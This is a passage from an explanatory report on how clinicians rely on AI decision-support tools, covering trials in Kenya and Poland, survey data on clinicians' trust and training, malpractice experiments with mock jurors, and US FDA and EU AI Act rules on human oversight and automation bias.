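*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of almost the same tool, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but could easily have missed the effect of a 13% fall in treatment errors.

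Its most useful evidence on reliance is a review of 1,000 red warnings by Kenyan family physicians:

| | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician followed it fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Reviewers thought the clinician's decision justified | 284 |

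Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 decisions, so at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved following it only partly or not at all. The main problem was therefore under-reliance, at least in the reviewers' judgement. The clinicians may have had reasons that were missing from the notes, such as a patient being unable to afford a test. The review included only 42 unsafe or inappropriate pieces of advice, so it provides little evidence about over-reliance.

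Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to act on warnings, which may be why clinicians fully followed so little of the advice. However, the two studies measured responses differently, so comparing their figures can't show how much the coaching helped.

### Detection without AI after routine use

Clinicians who rely on a system every day may get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of quality, is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In randomised trials, AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen has raised this rate, in one of them from 40.4% to 54.8%.

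Four Polish centres introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 and used it for some colonoscopies but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with an uncertainty range of about 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 endoscopists were experienced.

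The study could not rule out that something else changed at the same time. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so endoscopists may have been more rushed. Detection with AI in the later period was 25.3%, which was also lower than detection without AI in the earlier period. If AI normally raises detection, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the work had become harder. Lost skill could also explain the drop, because AI can highlight only what endoscopists bring into view, and they may have started searching less thoroughly.

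A third possibility is that the endoscopists kept their skill but paid less attention when the AI was off. Three months seems a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. The distinction matters because a reminder might restore attention, while lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by randomly assigning endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year, then testing all of them without it on both patients and recorded videos.

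Sánchez, who searched the literature up to August 2026, describes the finding as a signal that needs confirmation and bases the case for lost skill on this one study. The finding is reason enough for hospitals to measure endoscopists' detection without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI damages their skill.

### Why lost skill matters for judging the machine

A clinician can correct an AI's mistake only if she can find the right answer herself, so losing skill would also make her worse at supervising the system. The usual measures of reliance may not detect this decline.

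Clinician A from the X-ray example was right in 20 cases where the AI was wrong, and she kept her answer in 12 of them, an RSR of 0.60. Suppose that after a year of routine AI use she gets 10 of those 20 cases wrong at first but keeps her answer in 6 of the other 10, so her RSR is still 0.60. She now corrects the AI in 6 cases instead of 12, and her total falls from 173 right answers to 167, below the 170 the AI gets by itself. She also agrees with the AI more often, which a manager could mistake for growing trust in a good system.

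A hospital that wants to keep clinicians as a check on its AI has to test their unaided accuracy from time to time. A radiology department could hide the AI's result on a small random sample of films until the radiologist has entered her reading, then show it before she finalises the report. This would measure both her skill and her reliance on the AI without denying any patient its benefit.

### Comparing hospital records with experiments

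Response rates vary so much between deployed systems partly because "response" means something different in each.

| System | What counts as a response | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS | A clinician evaluated the alert, even to dismiss it | 89% |
| TREWS | A clinician confirmed sepsis, of alerts evaluated | 38% |
| Epic Sepsis Model, one health system | Staff acknowledged the alert | 13% |
| PRAIM safety net | A radiologist accepted the alarm after calling the film normal | 27% |
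| AI Consult, randomised trial | A clinician followed the advice fully | 20% |
| AI Consult, randomised trial | A clinician followed the advice at least partly | 77% |

Experiments rarely capture the first problem in this table, that clinicians may never look at the advice. Experimenters show participants each recommendation and wait for an answer, whereas clinicians on a ward also have other patients and alerts to attend to. Because unread advice neither helps nor harms, experiments may overstate both the benefit of right advice and the harm from wrong advice.

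In PRAIM, a study of German breast screening, radiologists rejected about three-quarters of the AI's false alarms, whereas in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This is not good evidence that radiologists are more careful with real patients, because the difference could come from any of several conditions. The PRAIM radiologists had committed to an answer before they saw the alarm, knew that most women screened do not have cancer, and had to decide only whether an examination needed another look. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw the suggestion first and had to choose an exact category.

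Every rate in the table also includes only cases where the system raised an alert, so none of them covers omission errors. TREWS failed to flag 18% of patients with sepsis, about 1,770 people over two years. If nurses and doctors came to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, those patients may have waited longer for antibiotics than they would have before TREWS was introduced. The hospitals could check by running TREWS on records from before its introduction to find the patients with sepsis it would have missed, then comparing their time to treatment with that of the patients it missed once in use.

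## Surveys, training on offer and legal duties

Surveys can ask doctors what they think of AI in general and whether anyone taught them to use it, which a deployed system's records, such as logs of dismissed alerts, can't show. Elsevier, a publisher that also sells decision-support tools, asked 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries about both between December 2025 and February 2026. In its report, *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), 49% said they used AI for work. This was 23 percentage points more than in 2024, according to Elsevier's press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026).

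Far fewer (37%) called AI tools trustworthy, as Rai reports in *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*. The share was 19% in the United States, 21% in the United Kingdom, 43% in India, 49% in China and 54% in Japan.

Elsevier also asked clinicians to rate their institutions. Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds* gives separate ratings for doctors and nurses, and they differ a lot:

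| | Everyone | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Rate access to digital tools as good | 41% | 30% | 51% |
| Rate governance of AI as good | 40% | 27% | 51% |
| Rate training in AI as good | 32% | 18% | 46% |

The combined figures are close to a simple average of those for doctors and nurses, so they describe neither group well. Fewer than one doctor in five thought the AI training was good, compared with nearly half of nurses. Nurses use AI less, so they may have had fewer chances to notice what their training left out.

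Elsevier's press release says that 68% of clinicians "report insufficient AI training" and 60% lack confidence in governance. Both figures are 100% minus the share of good ratings, so they may include clinicians who thought their training was average or had no opinion. It is safer to say that about a third of clinicians rated their training as good.

### Why a low trust score does not show under-reliance

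The 37% figure can't show whether most clinicians reject good advice. Unlike the Kenyan review of red warnings, the survey didn't look at what clinicians did with particular pieces of advice or whether that advice was right.

As with any trust questionnaire, the answers also need to be compared with the tools' accuracy. An American doctor thinking of a chatbot's advice on drug doses and a Japanese doctor thinking of an image reader could give opposite answers and both be right. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. For these reasons, Japan's 54% is not evidence of over-reliance.

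Among the clinicians surveyed, 49% used AI and 37% called it trustworthy, so at least 12% of respondents, about a quarter of users, used it without calling it trustworthy. That can be sensible, since Rai reports that clinicians mostly use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT to search the literature, look up drug information and prepare material for patients, and they can check much of that output before it affects anyone.

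Clinicians rated specialised clinical tools above general-purpose ones for reliability and safety, but 56% of AI users often used general-purpose tools and only 34% often used clinical ones. Cost and access may explain this better than trust does. Elsevier sells specialised clinical tools, so it has an interest in the comparison.

### What training clinicians can get

The share of American and Canadian medical schools with AI in the curriculum rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, a project page from the Association of American Medical Colleges. The association has since published *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, a national framework of the skills that students, trainees and practising doctors need.

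However, having AI "in the curriculum" can mean anything from optional lectures to required courses at American schools, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *'Clinical reasoning isn't going away'*. One school, Hackensack Meridian in New Jersey, teaches students to examine what goes into an AI tool and judge how far to trust it, and has set up a task force to decide how to define, teach and measure competence in AI. Charles Binkley, who directs AI ethics at its parent health system, thinks an AI scribe should not write a student's first clinical note, because students learn to reason by writing notes.

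Wang and Anderson (2026) reviewed 23 articles on medical AI education from 2016 to 2025. They found mostly short courses with nothing to reinforce them later, and more attention to procedural specialties than to general practice.

The main American guidance for hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). They say hospitals should train staff for their role and for the particular tool, tell them its limitations, consider general AI literacy courses as well, and decide which tools staff need regular retraining on. This role- and tool-specific training is closer to onboarding than the general courses in the Lahore trials were.

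In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a certification based on this guidance. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes the certification as voluntary, and the law firm Horty Springer (2026) says the standards include education and training on the AI tools the organisation uses.

Professional bodies mostly offer optional courses and principles. ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (September 2026) reported that the American College of Physicians had named competence as one of three ethical guideposts for using AI. The American Medical Association announced four online modules in August 2026 that count towards doctors' continuing education. In one, doctors work through simulated decisions with an AI that predicts a patient's risk of dying, and the topics include "appropriate clinical reliance".

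The AMA's simulator comes closest to a test of reliance, but the announcement doesn't say whether any of the predictions are wrong or whether the simulator scores how physicians respond to them. A physician could also finish a module on appropriate reliance having learned the principle but not how to tell when to rely on AI.

In their section on training, the Joint Commission and CHAI ask hospitals to document how they will train staff, but not to test whether the training helps staff tell right advice from wrong. A hospital could meet this request with slides and an attendance list. In the section on monitoring, they ask hospitals to test the AI regularly, which would at least give trainers the error rates they need. Hospitals could test staff on some of the same cases with little extra work.

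### A missed bleed before mock jurors

Clinicians also learn how to treat AI advice from what happens to colleagues who misjudge it. Two experiments tested how members of the public would judge a radiologist in a malpractice case. In the later one, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered permanent brain damage.

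The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two versions of the story. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports how many people decided she had failed in her duty of care. The table also includes results from the same group's 2025 experiment, which also involved a missed brain bleed.

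| What people were told | Decided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| 2025: no AI involved | 56.3% |
| 2025: AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025: AI also missed it, and people learned how often its clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| 2026: AI flagged the bleed, one reading | 106 of 142 (75%) |
| 2026: AI flagged the bleed, two readings | 74 of 140 (53%) |

The first two figures for 2025 come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, and the third from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

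The second reading lowered the share of people who sided with the patient by about 22 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 11 to 33. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says people were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading than after two, but the figure calculated from the counts is 41%.

As the preprint acknowledges, the experiment can't show whether the extra reading or the order made the difference, because the radiologist who read twice also formed her first opinion without the AI. A third version, in which she read the scan twice but saw the AI's result both times, would have separated the two effects. A real jury would also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case before deciding.

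### How liability can push clinicians to agree

Suppose a radiologist knows these results, and an AI flags a bleed on a scan where she sees none. If she overrules the AI and there is a bleed, she is in the worst position in the table. If she accepts the flag and there is no bleed, the patient may have an unnecessary test or a delay, but is unlikely to find out why, let alone sue. She therefore has a legal reason to accept the flag even when she is fairly sure it is wrong.

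Suppose, with invented numbers, that when she is this sure a flag is wrong, she is right 98 times out of 100. If she dismisses all 100 flags, she spares 98 patients a delay or a test and misses two bleeds. She gets no credit for the 98, but either of the other two patients could sue her. Accepting all 100 protects her but may harm patients. Someone having a stroke caused by a clot may need t-PA urgently, and a false report of bleeding would keep him from getting it.

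The pressure is weaker when the AI finds nothing, because a radiologist who sees a bleed that the AI missed risks little by reporting it. Fear of liability should therefore lower clinicians' relative self-reliance (RSR) mostly by making them accept false alarms rather than false reassurance.

This is an argument about incentives. Both experiments measured public opinion, and neither tested whether it leads radiologists to accept more flags. In the German screening programme, radiologists rejected 73% of the safety-net alarms, so any such pressure there was not strong enough to make them accept most of them.

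Reading first without the AI seems to remove most of the legal penalty for disagreeing with it. The 53% after two readings is close to the 56% with no AI, although the figures come from separate experiments. Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC (2026) that two readings take longer and that each practice has to weigh the time against the liability. The benefit may be only legal, since Xu and colleagues found about the same final accuracy whether the unaided reading or the AI came first. But radiologists who feel safe disagreeing with the AI may do so more often when they are right.

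Evidence about the AI's errors could also help. In the 2025 experiment, people were more lenient when they learned how often the AI's clear results were wrong. A hospital that measures where its system fails can therefore use the same figures to train and defend its radiologists.

### Who answers for the decision

State medical boards license American doctors and can discipline them. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a policy that advises the boards but does not bind them. It states that physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and should be held accountable for any harm.

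Under the policy, agreeing with the AI is not a defence by itself. A physician who follows its recommendation should be able to say why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. This is a good rule for calibrated trust because it bases the assessment of a decision on what the physician knew rather than on the outcome. Hawley's team wanted trainers to assess Patriot crews the same way when they made the right decision for a poor reason.

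But under the policy, a physician who disagrees with the AI has more to do than one who agrees. She should write down her reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. The reason should generally be that following the AI would have fallen below the standard of care. A busy doctor who is unsure may find it easier to agree. Boards could remove this imbalance by asking for the same short note whether the physician agrees or disagrees.

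The federation also expects physicians to know about a tool's design and training data, and to offer a reasonable interpretation of how even a "black box" reached its answer. Asking for that interpretation seems mistaken, because a radiologist can only guess why an image-reading tool marked a shadow, whereas the hospital can measure the tool's accuracy on similar films. The federation does say that hospitals should give physicians education, performance reports on each tool and a regular review of how well it works.

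The AMA takes a different approach in its October 2026 framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework, which isn't binding either, assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. If a hospital knew that its tool missed nodules behind the heart and never told its radiologists, the hospital would bear much of the blame. The US Army would likewise have borne much of the blame over Patriot's known faults.

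### What the US regulator asks of software

The US Food and Drug Administration decides which clinical software counts as a medical device and needs its oversight. It replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, and issued a further revision on 29 January. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria, and software that meets all of them is not a device:

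- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A tool that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results can be exempt. Software that reads medical images fails the first criterion, so it remains a device. Software for urgent decisions fails the last one, because the FDA thinks a clinician has too little time to review the basis for its recommendation. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can avoid oversight, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Most sepsis alerts presumably count as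 urgent too, though Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical.

The FDA attributes this caution to automation bias, including errors of both commission and omission. It recommends that developers meet the last criterion by describing the data behind the software, reporting its validation results (including any patient groups for whom performance is untested or varies widely), and pointing out missing information about the patient at hand. Clinicians need much the same information to calibrate their trust.

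The criterion requires only that clinicians be able to review the advice, so software can meet it even if they rarely do. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Physicians in the second Lahore trial could have questioned the errors planted in ChatGPT's advice, but often didn't. The criteria also depend on what the developer intends the software for, so they may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor opens on her own initiative. According to Elsevier, clinicians use general-purpose chatbots more than any other kind of AI.

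### What European law requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output (automation bias), and disregard or override that output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

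These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, gives the delay as 16 months for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 12 months for products covered by Annex I. Annex III uses, which include emergency triage, now have until 2 December 2027. Annex I products have until 2 August 2028, and include AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, as most image-reading systems do.

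A weaker duty already applies under Article 4, which requires providers and hospitals to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the amended version a binding "obligation of means", so an organisation must make an effort but need not achieve a result. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) adds that organisations need not guarantee that each person reaches a particular level of literacy.

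A hospital can probably meet this duty with a general course, whether or not the course changes how anyone uses AI. Article 26 could require more, because a hospital that must show its overseers are competent would have a reason to test them. But it sets no method for measuring competence, and a certificate of attendance may be enough unless regulators or courts ask for evidence that a radiologist can recognise her system's mistakes.
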